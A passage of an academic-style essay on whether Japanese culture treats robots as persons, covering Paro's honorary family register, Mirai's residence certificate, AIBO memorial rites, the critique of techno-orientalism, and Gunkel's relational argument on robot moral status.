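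Other accounts say the city of Nanto, in Toyama Prefecture, issued the document, whereas "the government" suggests a ministry. Nanto is plausible because municipal offices keep Japan's family registers. The city also had a local product to celebrate, since JAXA's *PARO for Emotional Support* (2019) places Paro's headquarters there. Some accounts date the event to 2011, but 2010 is more likely because Robertson gives that year in both her talk and her essay for the Society for East Asian Anthropology. Only the city's own record could confirm the year. The date of birth is odd because Paro had already been on sale for several years by November 2010. It may be the day the city issued the document.

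Whether the document had legal force depends on what a koseki does. Jones (2018) explains in *The Robot Koseki* that each one covers a family unit, normally a married couple and their children with the same surname. It records births, deaths, marriages, divorces and adoptions, and many of these changes take legal effect only when someone registers them. A couple who hold a wedding but never register the marriage are not legally married. An All Nippon Airways crash in 1966 killed twelve newlywed couples, none of whom had registered their marriage, which reportedly complicated compensation negotiations. Heirs use a chain of koseki extracts to show that nobody else has a claim to an estate. In 2015, couples completed about 88% of divorces just by filing the paperwork.

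Paro's koseki can only have been an imitation of a real one, because a register with these functions cannot include a robot seal. Only Japanese nationals can have a koseki, and nationality normally passes from parent to child. The *Family Register Act* (1947), available in English from Japanese Law Translation, has sections on births and on acknowledging parentage, but Shibata was Paro's father only in the sense that he invented it. If the law had made them father and child, they would owe each other support as relatives. It would also be unclear which Paro had become Japanese, because Paro is a product with many copies. City officials run the registers under national law, and the Ministry of Justice has jurisdiction over the system, so a mayor could not have created a new kind of family member by issuing a certificate.

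Comics may also have influenced the decision to call Shibata the father. Jones summarises the robot laws that Tezuka wrote for Mighty Atom, one of which requires a robot to call the human who made it "father". Many Japanese readers would have recognised the idea, whether or not anyone in Nanto was thinking of the comic. Under Tezuka's laws, robots are also born to serve humans and may not go abroad without permission, so even in that fictional world a robot with a father was not the equal of a human child.

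Foreign residents appear in the system only as notes in the koseki of a Japanese spouse or child. To get their own koseki, they must become Japanese citizens and give up any other nationality. Jones traces part of this exclusion to the Japanese empire, which kept separate registers for Koreans and Taiwanese and gave the people in them fewer rights. When the peace treaty took effect in 1952, everyone in those registers lost Japanese nationality. The state went by the register rather than by ancestry or way of life, so ethnically Japanese people who had married into Korean or Taiwanese families lost their nationality too, while Koreans and Taiwanese who had married into Japanese families kept theirs.

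The koseki is also a poor example of ancient Japanese thinking about families. The Meiji government introduced a national system soon after 1868 to track, tax and conscript people. It later replaced this with a system tied to the Civil Code of 1896, which drew heavily on European models. Jones warns that Western observers are tempted to explain Japanese family law by vague notions such as "culture" or "tradition".

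### A register for real robots

Jones himself proposes a register for robots, but he wants it to make people answerable for what their machines do. He argues that academic definitions of "robot" are of little use to regulators, because it would usually be unclear whether a machine met them. A register would avoid this problem by counting only machines that met its technical and legal criteria as "Robots" with a capital R. The law could then reward registration. For example, people responsible for a registered robot might have to pay for harm only if they had been negligent, while those responsible for an unregistered one might have to pay even if they had been careful.

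Jones chose the koseki as a model because robots resemble children in some legally important ways: both move around unpredictably and can injure people, and someone else may be responsible when they do. A robot register could connect each machine with its manufacturer, programmer, owner and user, much as a koseki connects a child with its parents, so that anyone the robot injured could find out whom to hold liable. Jones suggests that the law might treat robots as "perpetual children". He stresses that he does not recommend the koseki for regulating human families. He considers the system rigid and discriminatory, but thinks these features would be useful for machines, since regulators would want to favour robots that met the criteria.

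Schroeder's *Robots and Rights* discusses Jones's proposed register alongside Gunkel's book *Robot Rights*, but a robot could be registered without having any moral status, just as a car can. Jones does ask why, if people worry about the abuse of robots, the law should not let robots sue their abusers or let others sue on their behalf. Such lawsuits would bring the law closer to treating robots as beings that people can wrong. But he raises the idea as one of several that writers on robot law had overlooked, and his case for a register does not depend on it.

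### A chatbot in Shibuya

In November 2017 Shibuya, a ward of Tokyo, gave a residence certificate to Mirai, a chatbot with the character of a seven-year-old boy. According to the World Economic Forum's *This AI has officially been granted residence* (2017), Mirai could hold text conversations and make light-hearted edits to selfies people sent. The project was also meant to give residents a way to share their opinions with officials. ISPR's *In trend with huge implications, Japan grants residency to an AI chatbot* (2017) quotes a statement in which the ward listed Mirai's hobbies as taking pictures and observing people, and reports that officials expected the certificate to make the ward better known.

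Japan's register of where people live, the basis for residence certificates, is separate from the koseki, and as Jones notes, it has included foreign residents since 2012. Shibuya's foreign residents could therefore have residence certificates too, so Robertson's objection to Paro's koseki does not apply to Mirai's certificate. The certificate also lacked the usual practical consequences, since Mirai did not need the home or school place that a real seven-year-old resident would.

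The World Economic Forum article presents the certificate as part of a trend towards recognising AI systems as citizens or residents, and raises the question of what rights such systems should have. An earlier, less momentous case was Niiza's registration of Astro Boy as a resident. Nobody thinks Niiza's officials believed that a cartoon character could suffer or vote. Certificates like these are amusing because everyone knows that the real ones are for people. If officials and the public already regarded robots as persons, the certificates would not have been funny and probably would not have made the news.

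### Memorial services for AIBO

Sony released AIBO, its robot dog, in 1999, and the first 5,000 in Japan sold out in twenty minutes. The company ended the line in 2006 and stopped repairing the older models, which distressed many owners. White and Katsuno, in *Toward an Affective Sense of Life*, describe how a former Sony employee, Nobuyuki Norimatsu, then founded a repair company called A-FUN. Its staff called repairs "surgery" and the AIBOs they took spare parts from "organ donors". Norimatsu needed more donors, but some owners found it hard to part with a broken robot they thought of as family. He asked Bungen Ōi, a Buddhist priest he had heard on local radio, to hold a memorial service for the robots.

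Ōi held the first service in 2015. White attended the sixth, in April 2018, at Ōi's temple in the countryside. The priest faced 109 robots lined up on an altar and chanted from the Lotus Sutra, the main scripture of his Nichiren school of Buddhism. He then moved along the row with prayer beads and set the spirits free from their mechanical bodies. A small humanoid robot called Palro recited the closing sutra. Around fifty people came, and A-FUN's employees outnumbered the owners. Afterwards the employees boxed the AIBOs and sent them to the company, which would use their parts to repair others.

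The service therefore had both a ritual purpose, to release the robots' spirits, and a practical one, to help owners let A-FUN dismantle the robots. This was not necessarily cynical, since families of human organ donors also take comfort in knowing that part of a relative will help someone else to live. The temple receives donations for the services, but both Norimatsu and Ōi firmly deny that money is the motive. Norimatsu says that the services helped his company as well as his customers, and that they contributed to Sony's decision to bring the robot back in 2018.

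The Buddhist rite that Ōi performs, *kuyō*, has long been held for objects, including dolls and, since at least the Edo period, worn-out sewing needles. Someone can thank a needle without believing that it is a person, so a similar rite for a robot does not show that its owner believes the robot is a person. White and Katsuno also mention research linking the growth of such services in the late twentieth century to temples' need to replace lost income. Ōi, however, saw his own service as new, telling them, "You won't see any other priest doing a ceremony like this one!"

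He had written the closing prayer himself. In it he refers to dynamite, radium and Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, and warns that technology can do harm or good depending on how people use it. He then states that there is no difference between animate and inanimate things, which appear separate only because humans observe them superficially. He ends by asking that the feeling of those present reach AIBO and "the spirit seemingly within the machine". White and Katsuno chose the word "seemingly" because the Japanese phrase leaves open whether AIBO has a spirit. Ōi understood the robot as a simulation of life.

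Ōi's account of how he came to his view counts against explaining the services by an old religious inheritance. He had learned during his Buddhist training that mountains, rivers, grasses and trees all have buddha-nature, but had not understood what this meant. He said he finally grasped it through AIBO, by feeling rather than thinking. If a priest needed AIBO to make sense of the doctrine, Sony's customers had probably not been applying it to machines all along.

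### Amusement and the "sense of life"

White and Katsuno were more interested in how AIBO comes to seem alive than in whether people believe it has a soul. Japanese engineers call the quality of seeming alive *seimeikan*, or "sense of life". They try to build it into a robot, and users learn to feel it. On this account, people can acquire and practise the capacity to experience a robot as alive, and that capacity changes with the market and the technology.

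Sony's designers thought a robot had to be surprising and fun, and move like an animal, to give people this feeling. They started from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and kept the rule that a robot must not harm a human. They replaced obedience with a requirement that AIBO love its owners, and they allowed it to say nasty things now and then when it had to listen to their sloppy talk. They also gave it a model of basic emotions and four stages of development, from infancy to adulthood, during which its personality would depend on how people treated it. The engineers considered programming AIBO to die but decided this would be a bad idea for an entertainment robot. Owners added death as a fifth stage themselves when the machines wore out.

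White and Katsuno found that the most important attitude was amusement, a playful openness to treating a robot as alive that people cultivate without forgetting it is a machine. Ōi joked constantly and compared the services to nursery rhymes and a Beatles song. When the anthropologists pressed him to explain how a robot had taught him about buddha-nature, he answered in English, "Divine mercy." Another interviewee, a media consultant named Matsunaga, agreed that the things he owned had spirits, explaining, "it's because I want to think so". White and Katsuno spent a long time trying to resolve such contradictions before concluding that their interviewees enjoyed them.

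This helps explain why surveys about souls in things are hard to interpret. Matsunaga could truthfully answer "yes", but his answer would reflect a wish and a pleasure as much as a belief. Amusement does not make people's affection insincere, since children can love a doll they are plainly playing with. But it makes the services weak evidence about moral status, because someone can play at treating a robot as alive without claiming that a person could wrong it, although some of the owners may think so.

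White and Katsuno mostly report conversations with priests, engineers, Norimatsu and Matsunaga, who had worked with robots or thought about them a great deal. The article includes much less from the owners, who had the most reason to grieve. An owner who had lost a companion of fifteen years might not have found the subject amusing. White and Katsuno call the services a marginal scene, and their findings are most useful as an account of how some influential enthusiasts and professionals relate to robots.

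They also see a commercial risk in the sense of life. A company can learn from the pleasure that owners take in a robot how to design the next one, and a robot that invites affection can collect data about its owner's emotions. Sony's 2018 model has a virtual counterpart in a smartphone app. The head of Sony's robotics business has said that the robot's essence lives on the company's servers, and compared it to a temple's principal object of worship. This sounds like techno-animism, but he is also telling customers that the most important part of their pet is on a computer that Sony controls.

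### Robots in temples

Mindar, an android version of Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion, preaches at Kōdaiji, a Zen temple in Kyoto. Senior monks developed it with roboticists from Osaka University. The head monk, Tenshō Gotō, told White and Katsuno that he first wanted to recreate the historical Buddha with machine learning, but engineers at Google and Microsoft said this was not yet possible. He settled for an assistant that could explain the Heart Sutra's teaching of emptiness. He said that statues have always helped spread Buddhism and that nobody had updated them for roughly two thousand years. He and his colleagues joked that a robot was ideal for teaching Buddhism because it has no attachment to a physical body. By its makers' account, Mindar is a new kind of religious statue that helps people understand a text, and they did not need to decide whether anyone could wrong it.

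An earlier robot priest shows how much an interpretation can differ from what the people involved said. Gygi discusses a machine at a Yokohama cemetery that a magazine called a "Buddhist Monk Machine" in 1993. Later scholars cited it as an example of Shinto techno-animism, which required treating a Buddhist robot as a Shinto one. But Ben Hills, an Australian journalist, had interviewed the robot's designer and the chapel's curator, who explained that it never forgot an anniversary, never made a mistake and performed the service for free. Gygi accepts that a machine can have religious meaning as well as economic uses.

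### How a particular thing comes to seem alive

Gygi uses the phrase "technology of animation" for encounters as well as rituals like the consecration of statues, and applies it to robots too. He arranges the cases on two scales.

One scale runs from objects that become almost part of their user to objects that people cannot see into or understand. A skilled calligrapher's brush is at the first end. An onlooker may feel that it moves with a life of its own, but the life it seems to have is the calligrapher's. At the other end, some Japanese temples keep a statue of the Buddha hidden and almost never display it, which makes it seem more powerful.

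The other scale runs from docility to resistance. A tool that does exactly what its user wants is docile, while one that does not can seem to have a will. Gygi cites the anthropologist Alfred Gell on "vehicular animism" among Western drivers, who do not believe that cars are alive but may feel that one has broken down out of malice. Both the brush, which is absorbed and docile, and the broken car, which is opaque and resistant, can seem alive for a moment.

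Akinori Kubo's fieldwork with AIBO owners provides the best example of resistance. The owners met regularly to exchange robot clothes and software they had written. At one meeting, an AIBO walked up to a paper screen, stopped, looked around and pushed its head through the paper. The other owners looked worried and laughed, while its own owner ran over to free it. Sony's developers would have said that the sensors had failed to recognise paper as an obstacle, but the owner attributed the incident to the robot's mischievous, reckless personality.

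Kubo argues that this personality depended on what AIBO had physically done, on the fragile screen and on an owner who ran to the rescue. In Kubo's account, the owner did not simply project it onto the robot, and no "Japanese culture" in which everything is animate produced it. If nobody had come, Gygi writes, the same movement would have looked like a malfunction. Voice recognition had a similar effect. AIBO responded poorly to some people's voices, and when it ignored their request for a paw, it seemed to dislike them. Only the paper in the screen is distinctively Japanese, and a robot dog that knocked over a Christmas tree in an American home could acquire the same reputation.

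The owners Kubo studied found AIBO an "enigmatic existence" and did not say that it had life in the full sense. Their description fits Gygi's idea that opacity helps make a thing seem alive. It also limits what anyone can infer from their affection, since even these owners, who were among the most devoted robot owners in Japan, distinguished AIBO from a living dog.

Gygi's account has clear advantages over the techno-animism thesis. It explains why people grow attached to one robot and not another, and it applies outside Japan without adjustment. It also fits the factory robots at Fanuc, which lost their names as they multiplied. But its scales are so broad that it is hard to think of behaviour that would count against the theory, since on this account both obedience and disobedience can make an object seem alive. Testing it would require predicting which kinds of robot will seem alive to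 whom.

Gygi discusses a short play with two household robots. Most of the audience said on a questionnaire that the robots seemed to have a mind or heart. Hiroshi Ishiguro, who worked on the play, attributed this to the precise timing of the interaction between robots and actors. One of the robots refuses to do the work it was built for, and Gygi thinks this refusal made it seem to have a mind. Both explanations are reasonable, but nobody compared the play with a version in which the robot did as it was told.

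Other examples in Gygi's chapter suggest that some people like robots because they believe robots have no mind. At one event, a disabled person wept with joy because an android called Asuna kept looking at them. This person worried when people stared, and suspected that those who looked away found the sight distressing. An android had no hidden judgments. Gygi's friend Jun watched small robots fall over and get up again in a dance performance in London, and found them cuter than children or animals because they had no ego and asked nothing of anyone. In these cases, people's fondness for the robots depended on not seeing them animistically. A robot that could be hurt or offended would have been less soothing, because it would have had claims of its own.

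### Taking roboticists at their word

White and Katsuno worry that academic accounts of animism can explain away the intimacy between people and robots. Gray similarly objected to scholars who only deconstruct what roboticists say. Humanities scholars call one alternative "reparative", a term the literary theorist Eve Kosofsky Sedgwick used for reading to find what sustains people, in contrast to suspicious reading, in which the reader expects to find hidden power. A scholar taking a reparative approach to robotics might show that an engineer's history is wrong, but would also ask what talk of kami or compassion helps the engineer to do.

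Gray treats her informants' references to religion and cartoons as "cultural vocabularies" with which particular groups of roboticists understand and justify their work. She says these references are not evidence of a single Japanese worldview. This approach suits engineers' interest in *kokoro*, a word that covers both heart and mind. White and Katsuno describe a 1985 Japanese project, sponsored by the games company Namco, on robots that would satisfy people's emotional desires, read their emotions and have emotions of their own. The American computer scientist Rosalind Picard set out her similar programme of "affective computing" ten years later. Someone who dismissed all talk of a robot's heart as nationalist branding might miss this work and a real difference in what some engineers were trying to build.

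Japan's industry ministry also promotes an idea it calls Robot Friendly, which encourages businesses to adapt buildings and working routines to suit ordinary robots, for instance by installing lifts that can communicate with them. A suspicious reader would notice that the state is asking everyone else to make room for an industry's products. A reparative reader might take the name more seriously and see an attempt to accommodate machines with limited abilities instead of expecting them to perform like people. Both readings could be correct, and neither depends on an essentialist claim about Japanese culture, because "friendly" here describes a building, and a lift that a robot can call would be just as useful in other countries.

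The approach can let essentialism back in when a scholar stops asking whether a claim is true. Ōi's prayer includes the conviction that "this sensibility particular to Japanese can save contemporary civilization". White and Katsuno accept the published criticism of such claims and say that they do not want to reproduce them, but they are mainly interested in the feeling that the service creates. A reader charmed by Ōi could easily forget that this claim is wrong about who can feel affection for a machine, since American soldiers have also held funerals for a bomb-disposal robot.

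Gray's emphasis on particular communities is a good safeguard, as long as she keeps to it. An engineer who says that Shinto inspired a design is probably the best authority on that, but if the same engineer says that Shinto makes the Japanese accept robots, the claim covers more than a hundred million people and needs the same evidence as it would from anyone else. Gray blurs this distinction when she praises the Osaka pavilion for presenting robots as "inheritors".

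## How do foreign accounts make Japan a nation of robot lovers?

In the 1980s, American media often described Japanese people as robots who worked without rest or feeling. More recent foreign accounts describe them as gentle animists who welcome robots as friends. Critics call both images techno-orientalist because both assign a whole nation a single, unusual relation to machines. This criticism helps explain how the insult turned into a compliment so easily. The criticism fits less well when the speaker is Japanese, and some critics use the term so loosely that it would cover almost any claim about a cultural difference.

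### Fear of Japanese industry

The British media scholars David Morley and Kevin Robins named the idea in *Techno-orientalism* (1992) and returned to it in a 1995 book chapter subtitled "Japan Panic". The panic was about economic power. Many Europeans and Americans had assumed that their countries were the modern ones and that the rest of the world would follow. When Japanese firms took the lead in some industries, anyone who equated advanced technology with the future had to accept that the future might be Japanese. Roh, Huang and Niu, in *Technologizing Orientalism*, quote Morley and Robins's description of a future that seemed to be "transcending and displacing Western modernity".

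Iwabuchi (1994), in *Complicit exoticism*, cites Morley and Robins on a comforting explanation of Japanese competition, which was that European and American firms were losing because they obeyed universal principles and a moral code. This explanation made failure in the market almost a sign of moral superiority. The stereotype of the Japanese worker as a robot offers similar comfort, since there is no shame in being slower than a machine. Iwabuchi agrees with Western critics that Japan was using its supposed uniqueness to excuse its trade surplus, but he objects that they still treated the Japanese system as alien.

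In their introduction to a 2015 collection on techno-orientalism, Roh and colleagues define the term as imagining Asia and Asians "in hypo- or hypertechnological terms", that is, as having either too little technology or too much. One of their earliest examples is Fu Manchu, a fictional villain who first appeared in 1912. In one part of the series he plots to kidnap European engineers to strengthen China, which implies that China lacks their skills. In another he commands all the resources of science, past and present.

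Techno-orientalism often places Asia in the future, while the Orientalism that Said described mostly places it in the past. Techno-orientalism therefore tends to express Western anxiety about losing the lead rather than confidence in holding it. Roh and colleagues add that people in Asia and the West now produce the images together, while Said was mainly concerned with Western authors. But they think the images still serve Western purposes, presenting Asia as a threat, a model or a backdrop. William Gibson, whose cyberpunk novels did much to make Tokyo look like the future, called the city his "handiest prop shop" and "sheer eye candy".

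The Japanese critic Toshiya Ueno focuses more on how the images affect people in Japan. In an essay for YIDFF, the Yamagata documentary film festival, he compares techno-orientalism to a two-way mirror. Western viewers look through it at Japan, misunderstand what they see and also see themselves. Japanese viewers use the Western picture to explain themselves, and so misunderstand Japan too. Ueno calls the figure in the mirror the "Japanoid" because it does not correspond to actual Japanese people. He also thinks nobody can get past the mirror to a "real" Japan. That goes too far, because surveys and fieldwork can show that a particular claim is false, even if no one ever describes the country completely.

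### Likening people to machines

In the 1970s the German band Kraftwerk performed with stiff, robotic gestures, which Ueno says they reportedly copied from Japanese businessmen in Europe. He quotes Morley and Robins on the stereotype behind the joke, that the Japanese have "no feeling, no emotion, no humanity".

This comparison lowers people's standing because most listeners assume that machines have no moral status. An owner can run a machine all night, replace it or scrap it without wronging it. Calling workers robots therefore suggests that long hours do not hurt them and that they have no claim to what other workers need. Roh and colleagues trace this idea to nineteenth-century attitudes to Chinese labourers in the United States. In a 1902 pamphlet, the American Federation of Labor argued that Chinese men could withstand physical deprivation that American and European workers could not.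 The federation wanted to keep Chinese workers out of the country, but an employer could have used the same premise to justify hiring them and treating them badly.

In 1982, two white autoworkers in Detroit fatally beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draughtsman who did not work in the car industry. According to Roh and colleagues, the killers saw Chin as an embodiment of Japanese car manufacturing, and also as a factory machine that they had to dismantle. The first claim fits the anger over Japanese imports at the time, but the second is a guess about the men's thinking, and their introduction gives no evidence for it. Even without the second claim, the case shows the danger of the stereotype, because hostility to Japanese industry could lead to the killing of a man who was not Japanese.

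Tan (2023), in *Ask Not What Your Robot Can Do for You*, discusses the martial artist Jet Li's decision to turn down a role in two sequels to *The Matrix*. Li said the production wanted to record all his moves for a digital library, which it would own and could keep forever as he grew older. Tan connects this with the treatment of Asian performers as already less than human. The case is also a dispute about labour, and by 2023 Hollywood's background actors had similar worries about scans of their bodies.

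Earlier foreigners in Japan had not seen its workers as robotic. Iwabuchi quotes German missionaries from around 1900 who found them unsystematic. One complained in 1908 that the Japanese worker took a holiday whenever he liked and left the company if anyone scolded him. Iwabuchi argues that schools and workplaces later spread the values of the samurai, who had made up only about 6% of the population. If Japanese workers did become more disciplined, foreigners mistook their learned discipline for an innate trait.

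### From robots to friends of robots

Gygi finds it ironic that the industrial robot was a metaphor for the Japanese as rule-bound in the 1980s, while thirty years later foreign commentators and Japanese officials used the humanoid robot to portray the Japanese as friendly animists.

Jennifer Robertson's 2010 article in The American Interest contains both images. She begins by rejecting the stereotype of Japanese people as automatons who "slaved 24/7 for the glory of Japan, Inc." Later she names Shinto as the main cultural reason Japanese people see robots as benevolent living beings. She writes that most of them seem to have no qualms about a "posthuman" future, and expects every household to own a robot by 2016, which did not happen. A reviewer for The Japan Society found a similar inconsistency in her later book, in which she attacks essentialism but sometimes generalises about "the Japanese"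 and how "they" see the world. Robertson is among the sharpest critics of Japan's robot policy, so even an expert critic can repeat the flattering image.

Gygi also cites the scholar Robert Geraci, who wrote in 2006 that the Japanese enjoy robots partly because Shinto makes robots sacred. A few pages later, Geraci noted that factories had stopped consecrating their robots once the novelty wore off. Gygi calls techno-animism "a belief about belief", meaning a belief that foreign scholars hold about what Japanese people believe.

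The change from one image to the other was less tidy than Gygi's summary suggests. According to Šabanović (2014), the 1980s label "Robot Kingdom" already referred to a seemingly unique readiness to accept robotic companions as well as to Japan's lead in industrial robots. The friendly image was therefore circulating while Americans were still calling Japanese workers robots. The hostile image dates back at least to the Second World War, when Allied propagandists portrayed the Japanese as "an obedient mass with but a single mind", a portrayal that Iwabuchi notes they took from the Japanese government's own patriotic propaganda. So both images already existed, and people's preference between them changed. Robertson's observation that the insults faded along with the Japanese economy suggests why.

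In 2004 the literary scholar Kumiko Sato, in *How Information Technology Has Not Changed Feminism and Japanism*, described how Japan had presented itself as "exotic primitivism conjoined with high-tech supremacy". The two robot images combine these elements in different proportions. Both suggest that the Japanese draw the line between people and machines differently from others, whether as an insult that reduces people to machines or as a compliment that treats machines as people. Both images leave little room for Japanese people, such as carers, who find robots a nuisance.

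A compliment of this kind can easily become an insult again. Iwabuchi describes how, after the war, people first condemned the supposed Japanese preference for groups and hierarchy as a feudal remnant that stood in the way of democracy. By the late 1960s the economy had changed, and they were praising the same trait, described in much the same way, as the secret of Japan's economic success.

This flattering image can also do harm. If hospital managers believe that Japanese patients love robots, they have less reason to ask a particular patient whether he or she wants one. A patient who objects may seem difficult, and even less Japanese. Gygi worries that when writers treat robots as part of the national family, immigrants look more foreign than the robots do. *What Cyborgs Can('t) Do About Japanese Identities* (Sugawara, 2021) argues that the government's "Cool Japan" branding gave the country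 a humane image abroad, and links this branding to the forgetting of Japan's colonial aggression in Asia. These harms are plausible, but it would be difficult to measure how much the image contributes to any of them.

### Japanese authors of an exotic Japan

Many who describe Japan this way are Japanese. Iwabuchi takes the term "self-Orientalism" from Roy Andrew Miller, who wrote of "a culture vigorously determined to Orientalise itself". Iwabuchi uses his own phrase, "complicit exoticism", for the way Japanese and foreign authors support each other. Japanese authors define their nation by contrast with a selfish, individualistic West, and Western authors define the West by contrast with a collectivist Japan. They disagree about which is better, but their descriptions match, so each can cite the other as independent evidence.

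The American anthropologist Ruth Benedict wrote *The Chrysanthemum and the Sword*, her influential study of Japanese character, without having visited Japan. She relied on Japanese prisoners of war, and many Japanese readers accepted the book as an insight into themselves. Two decades later, the anthropologist Chie Nakane published a bestselling account of Japan as a homogeneous, hierarchical society, which the government helped to promote abroad. Iwabuchi cites the sociologist Nathan Glazer's judgment that American images of Japan rested largely on Japanese ones. Benedict's and Nakane's books belong to *nihonjinron*, or theories of Japaneseness, a genre in which at least 700 titles appeared between 1945 and 1978. According to Roh and colleagues, Sato argued that American cyberpunk revived this kind of thinking in the 1980s, because Japanese readers could read foreign fiction as confirming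 their country's superiority. Ito's essay continues this exchange between the two countries, as a Japanese author explains Japan to American readers by how it differs from America.

According to Iwabuchi, descriptions of Japan's national character do the most harm to people within Japan who do not fit them. When labour unions grew in the 1910s, advocates of the traditional household compared companies to families and blamed conflict on Western influence. Talk of "we Japanese" also hides the Ainu, Korean residents and other minorities, as well as women and the working class. Someone in Japan who dislikes robots is in a much less serious position, but the reasoning is similar, because descriptions of the national character leave no room for the objection.

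"Orientalist" may not be the right word for all this. Said connected Orientalism with domination, and Iwabuchi acknowledges that Japanese self-orientalism has no such power over the West. He adds that Japan did dominate its Asian neighbours and adopted the Orientalist view of them as inferior. Roh and colleagues ask whether techno-orientalism is still Orientalist when its main authors are Asian. They say that Japan's own accounts of its success in robotics are not always copies of a Western image. This seems right, since exhibitors at a Tokyo robot fair may boast about Japanese engineering just as exhibitors at a German car show boast about German engineering.

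The term "techno-orientalism" fits best when someone adopts foreigners' exotic image of their country and performs it. The Japan Times (2017) reports that the performance scholar Yuji Sone found techno-orientalism in Tokyo's Robot Restaurant, a burlesque show that attracted heavy media coverage. Sone also compared Honda's exhibitions of ASIMO in Japan and Australia to see what the company assumed about each audience. When a politician praises the national character to voters at home, "cultural essentialism" is a more exact term for the fault, and it does not imply that the politician got the idea from abroad.

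The same person may invoke culture on one occasion and reject it on another. Hiroshi Ishiguro shuddered when an interviewer mentioned the word "culture" in 2017, and he resisted the essentialism that talk of Japanese culture often implies. Eight years later he produced the Osaka pavilion, whose history of robots began with ancient tomb figures. It is therefore safer to apply the label to a particular statement or display than to a person.

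### The West that fears robots

The contrast with Japan also depends on a caricature of the West as uniformly Christian and afraid of robots. In The American Interest, Robertson illustrates Western fear with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and Chucky, the murderous doll of the *Child's Play* films. She concedes that industrial robots raise few moral qualms in the United States and that Japanese popular culture has some malevolent robots, but she keeps the contrast. *The Matrix* is a strange example to use for this contrast, because Roh and colleagues list the series among works that spread an Asian-influenced vision of the future.

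Robertson also mentions *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that introduced the word "robot", in which artificial workers rise up and destroy humanity. She says a 1924 performance in Tokyo set off a "robot boom" in Japanese popular culture. If so, Japan's enthusiasm for robots came partly from a frightening European story about them.

Western audiences can be as fond of robots as any in Japan. At a dance performance Gygi attended in London, the audience made loud, affectionate noises whenever the small robots fell over. The robots were Naos, developed by a company founded in Paris. Christianity does not predict attitudes very well either. The United States and Mexico, both mainly Christian, were at opposite ends of Bartneck and colleagues' scale for interaction with robots, though the Mexican sample was very small.

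When people in the West do fear intelligent machines, they often have practical reasons. Tan describes the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, in which writers wanted protection against studios that might use AI to produce cheap scripts. The doctrine of creation isn't needed to explain their objection.

Some of the best-known doubts about humanlike robots came from Japan. In 1970 Masahiro Mori, the roboticist often cited on the buddha-nature of machines, proposed what is now called the uncanny valley. He suggested that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, but feel disturbed when the resemblance is close but imperfect. Robertson explains in *No Place for Robots* that Mori gave this as a reason not to build humanlike robots. Fear of machines also has a literary history in Japan. *Robot Ghosts and Wired Dreams*, edited by Bolton, Csicsery-Ronay and Tatsumi, includes a chapter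 by Miri Nakamura on horror and machines in prewar Japanese fiction.

### Telling a comparison from a stereotype

Critics can stretch "techno-orientalism" until it condemns any report of a cultural difference and no longer identifies what a writer did wrong. Under Roh and colleagues' definition, portraying Asia with either too much technology or too little can count as techno-orientalism. Lozano Méndez (2009), in *Corrientes contemporáneas y diversificación del tecno-orientalismo*, extends the concept to Japanese cuteness and to images of China as an overpopulated catastrophe. Woodbury (2015), in *Techno-orientalism*, discusses a thesis by Annie Manion, who used the word for an inability to reconcile traditional Japan with Japan as a modern economic power. Manion applied it to academics who would not accept anime as legitimate Japanese culture. Woodbury finds her observation useful but says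 the "orientalist" label overcomplicates it.

Koepfli also warns that criticism of techno-orientalism should not lead people to ignore Japan's real technology sector. Japan does make a large share of the world's industrial robots, and reporting this is not stereotyping. Critics of techno-orientalism can also essentialise the West. Roh and colleagues write of "the West's project of securing dominance as architects of the future", which implies that several hundred million people share a plan.

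A better criterion is whether evidence could prove the claim wrong. In a supported comparison, researchers say who they studied, what they asked and which other group they asked. They report how much the groups overlap and do not treat a difference as proof of what caused it. Takahashi's finding about students and souls in things meets this standard, as long as nobody extends it to a whole nation's feelings about robots. Defenders of a stereotype can keep it whatever the results, because they count friendly robots as evidence of the national character and dismiss frightening ones as exceptions.

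Tan condemns techno-orientalism in her essay, but after visiting the maker of Lovot, a small robot that does no work and exists only for people to love, she writes that "the Japanese have a different relationship to technology, intelligence, and humanity". Her evidence comes from the company's founder and designer, and from the philosopher Watsuji Tetsurō, who found a relational idea of human beings in the Japanese word for "human". The founder has a commercial interest in promoting the robots, and Watsuji was arguing for an ethical theory rather than reporting public opinion. Tan is from Singapore and arrived sceptical, but she warmed to the robots within minutes, which suggests that good design can have this effect without a Japanese upbringing. Her proposal that people might learn something by caring for machines does not depend on the Japanese being different, and would be stronger without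 that claim.

Accounts from 2025 and 2026 are of mixed quality. News reports on Japan's 2026 robotics strategy gave economic reasons that readers can check, so the concept of techno-orientalism adds nothing here. Murakami's 2025 description of Japan as a "robot superpower" is reasonable for industrial robots but not for robots in homes. Gray's 2026 thesis is sound where she reports how particular roboticists explain their work, but not where she praises the Osaka pavilion for making robots "inheritors".

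Claims about China need the same test. Writers and artists use the word "Sinofuturism" for the idea that China is already the world's technological future, and most of this discussion still takes place outside China. Some of it is satire. The artist Lawrence Lek, for example, deliberately builds his Chinese future out of stereotypes such as copying, gaming and gambling. Ge and colleagues' survey of Chinese and American respondents is more informative. It supports a comparison between the two groups on feeling connected to AI, but reporting this as "the East" wanting to befriend AI would turn the result into a stereotype.

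## Would a welcoming culture show that robots have moral status?

Even if everyone in Japan believed that robots had souls, it would not follow that people can wrong a robot. Believing that a thing has a soul is different from believing that it matters morally for its own sake, and both beliefs could be false. The inference looks more promising on the relational view, which holds that moral status arises from how others treat and relate to a being, not from its inner properties. But philosophers who hold this view have a greater need than others to get the facts about Japan right, and they have trouble explaining what was wrong with societies that denied moral status to some human beings.

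### Gunkel's reply to the British principles

David Gunkel cited Japan in his book *Robot Rights* (2018) when discussing principles that Margaret Boden and colleagues had drawn up for Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). They called robots very special tools, but still only tools. Schroeder quotes their blunter version: "Robots are simply not people. They are pieces of technology".

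According to Kureha, Gunkel replied that this seems right from the standpoint of Western culture but not of other cultures, and that treating it as universal would be ethnocentric. He gave Japan as an example of a culture that treats robots as more than tools, citing Paro's family register, which had no legal force.

Warning against ethnocentrism is a much weaker claim than saying that robots have moral status. According to Leonardo's *Review of Robot Rights*, Gunkel does not try to settle whether robots deserve rights. Gunkel sets out the competing positions and argues for a relational approach in the last chapter. In Sentience Institute's interview *David Gunkel on robot rights* (2022), he says that current technologies "don't have interests" and that people need to work out how to fit these objects into their own moral and legal systems.

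He also distinguishes whether robots can have rights from whether they should. A legislature can give robots rights by passing a law. He mentions twelve American states that gave delivery robots the rights of pedestrians. These laws settled who has right of way at a crosswalk without implying that a robot is a person.

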